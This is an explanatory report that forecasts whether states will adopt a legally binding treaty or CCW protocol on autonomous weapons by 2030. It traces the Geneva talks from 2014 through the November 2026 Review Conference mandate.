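# Will There Be a Binding International Instrument on Autonomous Weapons by 2030?

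## What is being forecast, and what would count as a yes?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have argued about such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. At the most recent conference, in November 2026, around 100 countries supported new law on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. The forecast is whether states will adopt a binding text by the end of 2030 despite this opposition. The definition of a yes matters because diplomats could easily produce a non-binding text that newspapers would call a deal on killer robots.

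### Which weapons

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot picks the target and decides to fire. A drone launched over a stretch of front with instructions to strike any tank its software recognises is an autonomous weapon, because the soldiers chose only a type of target and the drone selects the tank and the moment to strike.

UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and define it in much the same way. The government experts who prepare the Geneva talks agreed a working description in September 2026. It covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out determine the specific targets and the timing, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). According to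 an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on the day of adoption that people have chosen the targets if soldiers have identified a particular enemy formation, but the system has chosen them if soldiers have named only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for.

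The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes the case for rules in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper published in June 2026. It argues that whoever launches an autonomous weapon probably does not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This increases the danger to civilians and makes it harder to obey international humanitarian law, the rules on the conduct of war, which require attackers to tell civilians from combatants and avoid excessive harm. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds to letting a machine decide to kill. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others. Russia's delegation replied to arguments of this sort at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations transcript headed *Seventh Review Conference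 of the High Contracting Parties*. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought that autonomy could reduce the harm weapons do.

### Binding texts and how they come about

A binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol attached to a treaty, that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A political declaration, such as the one on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, creates no legal obligations for the states that endorse it. The US declaration says military uses of AI should be ethical and responsible but recommends no prohibitions on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, criticises this gap in *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

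In a working paper of November 2026, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, as 日本時事新聞 reports. South Africa has warned about settling for something "of a political nature only". Diplomats deliberately use the word "instrument" to leave open whether the text will be binding. Since November 2026 the expert group has had the task of writing an instrument "without prejudging its nature", with a report due in 2028. The group could fulfil that task with a political declaration, which would not count as a yes for this forecast.

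A treaty begins with a mandate, a decision that sets what a negotiating body must produce and by when. After the body negotiates a text, adoption fixes the wording but does not yet bind any state. A state signs to announce that it intends to join. It takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, usually after domestic approval. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force and becomes law for them.

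Years can pass between these stages. States adopted the Geneva treaty on 10 October 1980 and opened it for signature the following April, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. Egypt signed on the day it opened but, according to the United Nations treaty register, has never ratified. Afghanistan signed the same day and ratified in 2017.

### The Geneva convention

That treaty is the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or CCW. It has 128 parties, the United States, Russia and China among them. The convention itself contains hardly any rules about weapons. It is a frame, and the rules sit in protocols, separate sets of binding rules that each deal with one kind of weapon. There are five, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes in *The Convention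 on Certain Conventional Weapons*:

| Protocol | Subject | Year of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 1980 |
| II | Mines and booby traps (amended 1996) | 1980 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 |

A state joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest, so each protocol has its own membership. In July 2023, the convention had 126 parties, of which 119 had accepted Protocol I and only 97 had accepted Protocol V. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would also bind only the parties that accepted it.

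The convention provides no separate signature for such a protocol. Instead, a party notifies the UN Secretary-General that it consents to be bound, and under Article 5 the protocol enters into force six months after twenty states, fewer than one in six parties, have done so. Even so, the blinding laser protocol, adopted on 13 October 1995, entered into force only on 30 July 1998, as a copy of the United Nations treaty record shows. Some parties take much longer to consent. Britain had still not ratified Protocol V, adopted in November 2003, when it printed the text for Parliament twenty years later as the UK Government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023).

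Adoption is the hard part. CCW meetings decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if none of the 128 parties objects. A party can let a decision pass without supporting it. In September 2026, Turkey let the experts' report through while putting on record that the group's work should never become the basis of a binding instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, writes that the consensus rule gives the United States or Russia a de facto veto, though every other party has the same veto. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which wants a treaty.

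The consensus rule developed through practice, and the word "consensus" does not appear in the convention. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority of the parties, and no fewer than eighteen, agree. Any state may attend, and the conference "may agree" on protocols, which it must adopt in the same manner as the convention itself.

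Between the main meetings, work on autonomous weapons continues in a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group"). The group is open to all parties, and government delegations conduct its discussions. It has existed since 2017 and in recent years has met for ten days a year. It too works by consensus, and it can recommend a protocol to a meeting of the parties but cannot adopt one. The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years.

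### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, decides by vote, and no state has a veto. Disarmament proposals go first to its First Committee. Every UN member sits on both bodies. The committee votes on draft resolutions each autumn and reports them to the full Assembly, which votes again. In October 2026 the committee passed a draft calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

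A resolution of this kind binds no one, but it can lead to a treaty that does. The Assembly convened the conference that wrote the CCW through resolutions in 1977 and 1978. A yes could therefore come about in two ways. On the consensus route, every CCW party accepts a new protocol or at least does not block it. On the majority route, willing states make a treaty through the Assembly or at a conference of their own, where no state has a veto.

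### The event and its deadline

The main question is whether states will adopt, by 31 December 2030, a multilateral instrument on autonomous weapons that is open to all states and legally binding on those that join. It could be a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) or a separate treaty. A CCW protocol would count as open because any state may join the convention and then accept the protocol.

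Adoption makes the best marker because it happens on one day, in public, and leaves a document behind. It also measures what is in dispute, which is whether states can agree on law at all. It says little about whether the law will matter, and so it needs company:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Adoption (the main event) | 31 December 2030 |
| Adoption, on the stricter date | 31 December 2029 |
| Entry into force | 31 December 2030 |
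| The United States, Russia or China consents to be bound | 31 December 2030 |

The expert group reports to the parties' annual meeting in 2028, so under the stricter deadline the parties could adopt a protocol from its present task only at the 2028 or 2029 annual meeting. A deadline of the end of 2030 adds a third meeting. The next Review Conference is in 2031, after every deadline in the table, but the parties can adopt a protocol without one, as they did with Protocol V at an ordinary meeting in November 2003.

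Entry into force is much harder. For a CCW protocol, the twentieth state would have to notify its consent by the end of June 2030. If the parties adopted a text at the end of 2028 and it took as long to enter into force as the blinding laser protocol did, it would take effect in the second half of 2031, which is too late. A treaty outside the CCW would set its own threshold, which could be lower.

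One of the three powers is enough for the fourth event, but a signature alone does not count. China ratified the CCW itself seven months after signing it, and the Soviet Union did so after fourteen months. The United States took almost thirteen years, from April 1982 to March 1995.

### Borderline cases

The awkward case most likely to arise is a hybrid, with binding and non-binding parts. The experts' drafts already resemble one. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains flat prohibitions on using certain weapons alongside measures that states "should" take, such as testing and training. A hybrid counts as a yes if states join it as a treaty and at least one of its provisions obliges them to do or avoid something with autonomous weapons. Voluntary annexes would not disqualify it; Protocol V has one. A text that is not a treaty does not count, however strong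 its wording. Turkey, for example, accepted the word "must" in the experts' report on the understanding that it only restated duties states already had.

A weak treaty would also count as a yes, because the forecast is about legal form and any test of strength would leave the result to each reader's judgment. A protocol adopted by the parties that did little more than apply existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons would count, though it would disappoint campaigners. The text could also cover only some autonomous weapons, such as those that target people, or define them differently from the experts.

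A regional treaty, open only to states in that region, does not count. Latin American and Caribbean states, the Caribbean Community and West African states have all issued declarations calling for binding rules, and one of these groups could in principle write its own treaty. That treaty would be real law, but it would not show whether the wider world can agree. If fifteen states wrote a treaty that any state could join, the answer would be yes, even if no others joined.

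By the same rule, a bilateral accord between the United States and China counts as a no. It would depend mainly on relations between the two governments and hardly at all on the Geneva talks, so including it would make the estimate less clear for both events. This is the least comfortable exclusion, because such an accord might restrain more weapons than a treaty among a hundred states that have few of them.

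A UN General Assembly resolution counts as a no, however large its majority, unless it adopts the text of a treaty. Resolution 80/57, passed in 2025, reaffirms that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law, but it is only a recommendation. A resolution that opens negotiations is also a no, because it only provides a mandate to negotiate. If the Assembly adopts a treaty's text by resolution, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the treaty counts as a yes from the day of the vote.

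The last case is a general treaty on military AI, which would count if it had binding rules specifically for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, even if those rules took up only one article. A general duty to use AI responsibly would not be enough, even if it covered autonomous weapons, because a state could join the treaty without accepting any rule specific to such weapons.

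## Why had the UN talks produced no treaty by September 2026?

By September 2026 the parties to the Geneva convention had been discussing autonomous weapons for twelve years. They had agreed on eleven principles, a series of reports and a list of elements that a future instrument might contain, none of it legally binding. By then a majority of the parties were on record as ready to negotiate. But the parties decide by consensus, and a few of them, most persistently Russia and the United States, objected whenever the talks came near a commitment.

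### Informal meetings and eleven principles, 2014–2019

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their reports informed the parties' annual meetings, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a page by the Geneva policy observatory Digital Watch. The chair of each meeting reported in his own name, so no delegation had to agree with the contents.

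That changed when the Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group in December 2016. The group first met in November 2017 and could adopt reports only by consensus. France and Germany suggested a political declaration that year, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but the group recommended neither.

States in the UN talks did agree on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and people stay responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. No state blocked the principles. They prohibit no weapon and add no duty, so a government that thought existing law was enough could accept them without giving anything up.

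Proposals that went further fared badly. The August 2019 session ran until three in the morning and produced a document that campaigners at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom called "minimalistic" in Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. They put most of the blame on Russia and the United States, which objected to treating human control and autonomy as critical issues. Russia also objected to wording about what the group's later work might lead to. The league is not neutral in this dispute, but both governments openly hold the view behind their objections, that existing law suffices, as Reuters reported through ThePrint in March 2026.

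### Four objectors in 2021, one in 2022

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first big test of whether the parties would negotiate. The expert group had met the week before and agreed on no recommendations. At the conference, Austria called for urgent negotiations on prohibitions, and New Zealand and South Africa called for negotiations on new law. The Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, stressed the "urgent need" for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which argued for a treaty outside the CCW.

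Despite a demand for treaty negotiations, the conference ended by telling the expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states protested that governments should invoke consensus "responsibly and seldom".

Human Rights Watch wrote that a "vast majority" favoured a binding instrument. This may overstate support, because a statement by a bloc does not mean every member is ready to negotiate. India, for example, belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but in September 2026 still wanted the experts to keep deliberating. Even so, nobody disputes that the opponents were few.

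In March 2022 Russia alone blocked the agenda of the expert group's meeting because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in informal talks behind closed doors. In July most states supported a German proposal to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others dissented, and the group met for ten.

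Consensus favours states that are content with existing law. If a meeting ends without an agreed text, the law stays as it is, as Russia and the United States say it should. The states that want new rules lose a year, so they have more reason to give way. Objectors seldom have to persuade the other states, because the chair needs a report that none of the 128 parties will block and has to soften a disputed line until the objection is dropped, or delete it.

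### Elements "without prejudging" their nature, 2023–2025

The group's May 2023 report affirmed that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). That November the parties gave the group its most ambitious task so far, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters of a treaty could point to the word "instrument", and Norway later insisted that the parties had asked for elements of an instrument, not just elements on autonomous weapons in general. Opponents could point to the phrase "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, and to the words "by consensus", which were also in the mandate.

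The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the GGE on LAWS from 2024 to 2026. In July 2024 he tabled a draft that he called the rolling text, and he revised it after each round of talks. Over three years the group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it, with informal consultations in between. All provisional agreements were subject to a condition that the group printed at the head of the draft: "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This is common practice in treaty talks and allows delegations to trade concessions on one paragraph for concessions on another, but it also left every delegation free to reopen any paragraph until the final night.

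Delegations did make progress on some disputes. Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore research school, reported in October 2025 that they had argued for much of the year over whether the definition should cover only "lethal" systems. Opponents of the word seemed ready to accept it once its meaning had widened to include injury to people and damage to objects. The dispute over "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was harder to settle. Some states called the phrase ambiguous, while others replied that the group should not be afraid to develop the law. Liu thought the group might well fail to agree by the end of its mandate.

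### How many states were ready to negotiate?

While the drafters argued, the number of states prepared to negotiate on the basis of their draft grew quickly. The best running count is in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

| Date | States in total | What was new |
|---|---|---|
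| September 2025 | 42 | Joint statement, read by Brazil |
| End of 2025 | 46 | Working paper on behalf of 44 states |
| March 2026 | 72 | 26 further states, many through group statements |
| September 2026 | 76, of them 70 CCW parties | Four further states, through an updated joint statement of 47 |

The first statement called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". France and Germany joined it, but Britain did not. Article 36, a British campaign group, complained about Britain's silence in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The group thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto a move to negotiations. The parties did not debate the statement when it came before their annual meeting as a working paper in November 2025. The meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching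 Critical Will.

Automated Decision Research's total of 76 includes any state that had backed negotiations on the draft, whether in its own statement or in a joint one. It credits each African party to the convention with the position they took as a group in March 2026. Some of the 76 have never said that the result should be legally binding. The most important caveat is that all of them were supporting versions under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final cuts.

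Automated Decision Research lists 130 states as supporters of a binding instrument in general, but that figure was built up over years of monitoring and includes states outside the convention, which have no vote in Geneva. The 70 parties that supported the draft are a better guide to what could happen inside the CCW, where they make up 55 per cent of the membership. That share exceeds the majority that Article 8 of the convention requires for calling a conference on a new protocol, an option that Panama wanted the parties to explore. However, supporting the draft was not a formal request for such a conference.

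Support for a binding instrument was weaker among the states that spoke most often. Of the 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session, 13 favour one, eight do not, and five have not declared a position. Only Russia, the United States and South Korea spoke ten times or more in the group's final week, counting up to the Friday morning.

### The last week

The expert group opened its final session on 31 August 2026 with a draft report that the chair had circulated on 7 July (UNODA, 2026). Supporters were already worried that the text would be weakened. In March, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to WILPF, and in August the ICRC (2026) asked states not to weaken the draft's definition.

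On Thursday 3 September the chair released a revised text and explained one of his deletions, a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the day's meeting, the paragraph had gone through numerous versions. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it is treaty language, while the chair thought that "should" might water down duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and suggested that states might return to it in future negotiations. The objectors avoided the binding wording, though neither side had persuaded the other.

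The objection had some merit. Some disputed duties, such as the legal review of new weapons, appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims that neither Turkey nor the United States has joined. An unqualified "must" could look like an admission that the duties bind them anyway. The American delegate told the meeting that he was otherwise content with the draft's structure, and that the remaining work was to state the law accurately. Turkey later stated for the record that it understood each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

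Several delegations tried to prevent further weakening of the revised draft that Thursday. Switzerland called it "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that more deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium's delegate argued that "the only way to build from here is up". The chair then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening. On Friday afternoon he stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting continue past its deadline as if the day had not ended. The parties adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, though the official date is 4 September.

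Human Rights Watch says that the final text drops the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that it narrows the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. If so, the group seems to have agreed to less on scope in 2026 than in 2023. Delegations gave similar accounts the following week at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a system's mission and targets. The ICRC regretted the loss of a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, which it said had enjoyed broad support.

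Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). Reuters reported that talks ran late amid opposition from states such as the United States and Russia, and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment (*States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for late and partly fundamental changes.

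So it is fair to say that both governments pushed for a weaker text and got one. It is harder to establish who struck out which line, because delegations settled much of the text informally. Other states had reservations too. According to the United States, the group ran out of time on some issues, including when states should review a modified system. France also listed that issue as needing more expert work.

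Much of the text survived the negotiations. The group agreed for the first time on a description of the weapons, affirmed that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law of armed conflict, and set out measures to reduce risk. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", and Germany's delegate found it excellent given how many ways the process could have failed. Liu's forecast that the group might not agree proved too pessimistic, but the group reached agreement partly by removing the points it disagreed about.

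The final report does not call for negotiations. In March the chair had told delegations, according to a United Nations transcript, that he would leave the way forward to the Review Conference. The report recommends that the conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The 47 states behind Brazil's statement and the African parties asked for negotiations that same week, but because the conference decides by consensus, a single party could refuse their request.

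### The Disarmament Commission

Like the CCW, the UN Disarmament Commission in New York works by consensus. It is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly, and every UN member state sits on it. It meets for about three weeks each spring and usually considers two topics over a three-year cycle. It sends recommendations to the Assembly but does not negotiate treaties.

In 1999 the commission agreed on guidelines for nuclear-weapon-free zones and conventional arms control. From 2000 to 2023 it agreed on substantive recommendations only twice, in 2017 on building confidence between states over conventional weapons and in 2023 on openness in outer space. Both covered voluntary measures. In the same period its members never agreed on nuclear disarmament, the commission's other standing topic.

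From 2024 to 2026, the commission considered emerging technologies in the context of international security, again alongside a nuclear topic. It could only advise the Assembly, so no outcome of that cycle could by itself resolve this forecast as yes.

The record before then is more useful, and it supports a low estimate for any binding text that needs the consent of every military power. The comparison has limits, though. Nuclear disarmament is a harder subject than autonomous weapons, and deadlock over it can block progress on the rest of a session. The CCW has also produced binding protocols by consensus, which the commission has no power to do. But the same kind of text got through in both New York and Geneva, with states affirming principles and voluntary measures while keeping their freedom of action.

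### Is consensus worth its price?

Supporters of the consensus rule argue that rules on autonomous weapons are of little use without the states that build them. Singapore made this argument at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate acknowledged that many regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but said that a premature one, without the states that have significant capabilities, would "hardly be considered effective". Four researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had made a similar point in an essay on whether to move the debate elsewhere. They noted that the expert group is one of the few remaining places where major powers still discuss arms control, and that a new forum might face the same geopolitical obstacles.

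Human Rights Watch blamed consensus decision-making, which it said limits agreements to what the least willing states will accept. In 2022 it predicted that the CCW would produce a voluntary commitment at best. Four years later, that has more or less happened. The parties have a non-binding text, which they reached by giving up provisions that most of them wanted.

Singapore's argument is mainly about whether a treaty would work, while Human Rights Watch's is mainly about whether there will be one at all. Singapore is right that the consent of the powers is valuable, but its case for waiting also assumes that they will eventually agree to something binding if other states are patient. The talks from 2014 to 2026 offer little support for that assumption. In September 2026 Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position on regulation had not changed. Equally, proving that consensus blocks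 a treaty does not prove that a treaty without the powers would restrain anyone.

The defence of consensus matters to the forecast even if it is wrong, because many supporters of a treaty believe it. South Africa wants a clear negotiating mandate and opposes another round limited to discussion, yet it warned the preparatory meeting against moving the talks outside the convention. Brazil wants a binding protocol and regards the CCW as the best path to one, though not indefinitely. The 76 states ready to negotiate were ready to do so in Geneva, with the United States and Russia taking part. Fewer would probably go ahead without them.

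## What did the November 2026 Review Conference decide?

On 21 November 2026, after a closed meeting in Geneva, negotiators announced that states would take two more years to propose rules on autonomous weapons, which might be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The parties did not open treaty negotiations, but they changed the expert group's task from listing elements of an instrument to writing one. How much that change matters depends partly on what governments had asked for.

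### The rival mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. Under their proposal, the expert group would negotiate a protocol in three sessions during 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. The seven listed no prohibitions, leaving those to the negotiators, who would start from the elements agreed in September, as Løvold reported. In a working paper of 13 November, they argued that states should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating instead of holding another round of discussions, according to 日本時事新聞.

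Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a draft of his own on 23 October. It had the same goal, a protocol, but allowed an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Schialer and the conference's Swiss president-designate, Julien Thöni, then held closed consultations on the draft with the missions in Geneva.

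In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The table compares these proposals with the result.

| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
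| Schialer | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year, 30 in all |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year, 20 in all |

Several European governments took positions between Schialer's and Washington's. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Both had supported negotiations in the 2025 joint statement, but evidently had not committed to a treaty as the outcome.

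Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in resisting binding rules. This account is second-hand and comes from the other side of the argument, but at least for Japan it fits the public record. In 2024, the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions.

### Russia and the observers

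The conference nearly failed to start. The week before, Russia refused to accept the agendas for the annual meetings on two existing protocols, covering mines and explosive remnants of war, unless the parties restricted when observer organisations could speak. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that under Russia's conditions, observers would speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach. Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States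 also objected to the conditions.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties got round this by meeting informally, without the observers. Much the same happened in November 2023, when a Russian objection to observers pushed the whole annual meeting into informal mode and the drafting behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2023 meeting still gave the expert group its mandate for the following three years, so such a procedural block does not rule out a decision on substance.

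The 2026 conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The parties could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and they dropped the preamble of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The final document does not identify who objected or give reasons.

Closed sessions also make the rest of the week harder to reconstruct. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting, but its publisher wants a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. The final document confirms the outcome it describes, and Thöni said publicly that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

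### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and a dozen states supported the seven countries' one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own midweek count. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which reposts a Swissinfo report, puts the number of states in favour of binding negotiations at nearly 100. By the campaign's count, support had not fallen by midweek, but the text then grew weaker.

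By Thursday evening the operative parts of Schialer's draft were all in square brackets, the mark diplomats use for wording that somebody has not accepted. From there, Løvold gives this sequence:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
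| Friday night | A "protocol" |
| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and no presumption |
| About 2.00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

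The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the CCW is itself a framework, and it lasted a few hours. The more consequential loss came later that night, when the presumption that the result would be a protocol disappeared. The majority was no longer asking the conference to decide that the result would be law. The text at 2.00 still contained the word "negotiate", but the negotiations could have produced a political declaration instead.

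Russia reportedly objected to the 2.00 text as well, both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation insisted he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, though some of them took this for a bargaining tactic. Either way, refusing to move gave Russia a strong position because any decision required everyone's agreement.

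The choice of verb matters less than the hours spent on it might suggest. "Consider and formulate", the alternative to "negotiate" on Thursday, came from the expert group's 2023 mandate, which CCW (2025) quotes, and "elaborate" was in the 2021 mandate. The difference is in what the group is asked to work on, which was "measures" in 2021, elements of an instrument in 2023, and is now the instrument itself.

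Fear of leaving with nothing helps explain why nearly 100 states accepted so little. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that this fear led Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, four of the seven states that had wanted a protocol within a year, to soften their positions in the last hours. The fear was reasonable because the expert group's mandate ran only to 2026, so without a new decision the group would have had no task in 2027.

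Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The adopted text does both, and no state blocked it.

### What the expert group must now do

The Review Conference decided that the expert group is to draw up, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states are to put them into practice. This account comes from 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted version of the conference's final document, since published by the UN disarmament office.

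The group will examine how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The last question leaves the oldest dispute in the talks open, because a delegation can keep arguing until 2028 that existing law is enough without obstructing anything.

The group's report must also include recommendations on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties will then decide at their annual meeting in 2028. Both the experts and the parties decide by consensus, so a government that opposes a protocol can keep the recommendation out of the report or, if that fails, object again when the parties meet.

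The conference also formally endorsed the elements the group agreed in September, so the drafters have a text to start from. The ICRC considers that text a weak base. It told the conference that the experts had been unable to agree on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions and had done little more than confirm the general principles of humanitarian law. It wants negotiators to take up its proposed bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people.

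The timetable is:

| Date | Meeting |
|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027 | Expert group, first session |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | Expert group, second session |
| 10–12 November 2027 | Annual meeting of the parties; the chair reports on progress |
| 2028 | Ten more days of expert meetings, then the report to the annual meeting |

The group will meet for ten days in 2027, compared with 25 under the seven states' plan and 15 under Schialer's. It has spent 30 days on the list of elements and has 20 left to turn the list into an instrument and decide what kind of instrument it will be. The conference did add one full-time post to the convention's small support unit. It estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700. If costs rise in proportion, Schialer's five additional days a year would have cost about $175,000, a small sum for 128 governments, though the money would still have to be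 found.

### Two readings of the result

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the decision a "significant achievement" but said the glass could look half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

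Thöni told AFP that the coming work should establish "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states could regulate instead, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. His remark went further than the mandate, from which the parties had just struck the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Nothing in the mandate forbids the group from writing prohibitions, but other delegations will read it more narrowly than he did.

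Campaigners strongly criticised the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that states had missed the chance to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but it saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal.

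These people had a stake in how the conference was judged. The Swiss government and the UN disarmament office ran or serviced it and would have been embarrassed if it had collapsed. The campaigns want a treaty, and some of them want governments to give up on the CCW and make one elsewhere; each failure in Geneva strengthens their case. The two camps still agree that the parties have not committed themselves to binding rules, but they disagree on whether a text without legal status brings a treaty any nearer.

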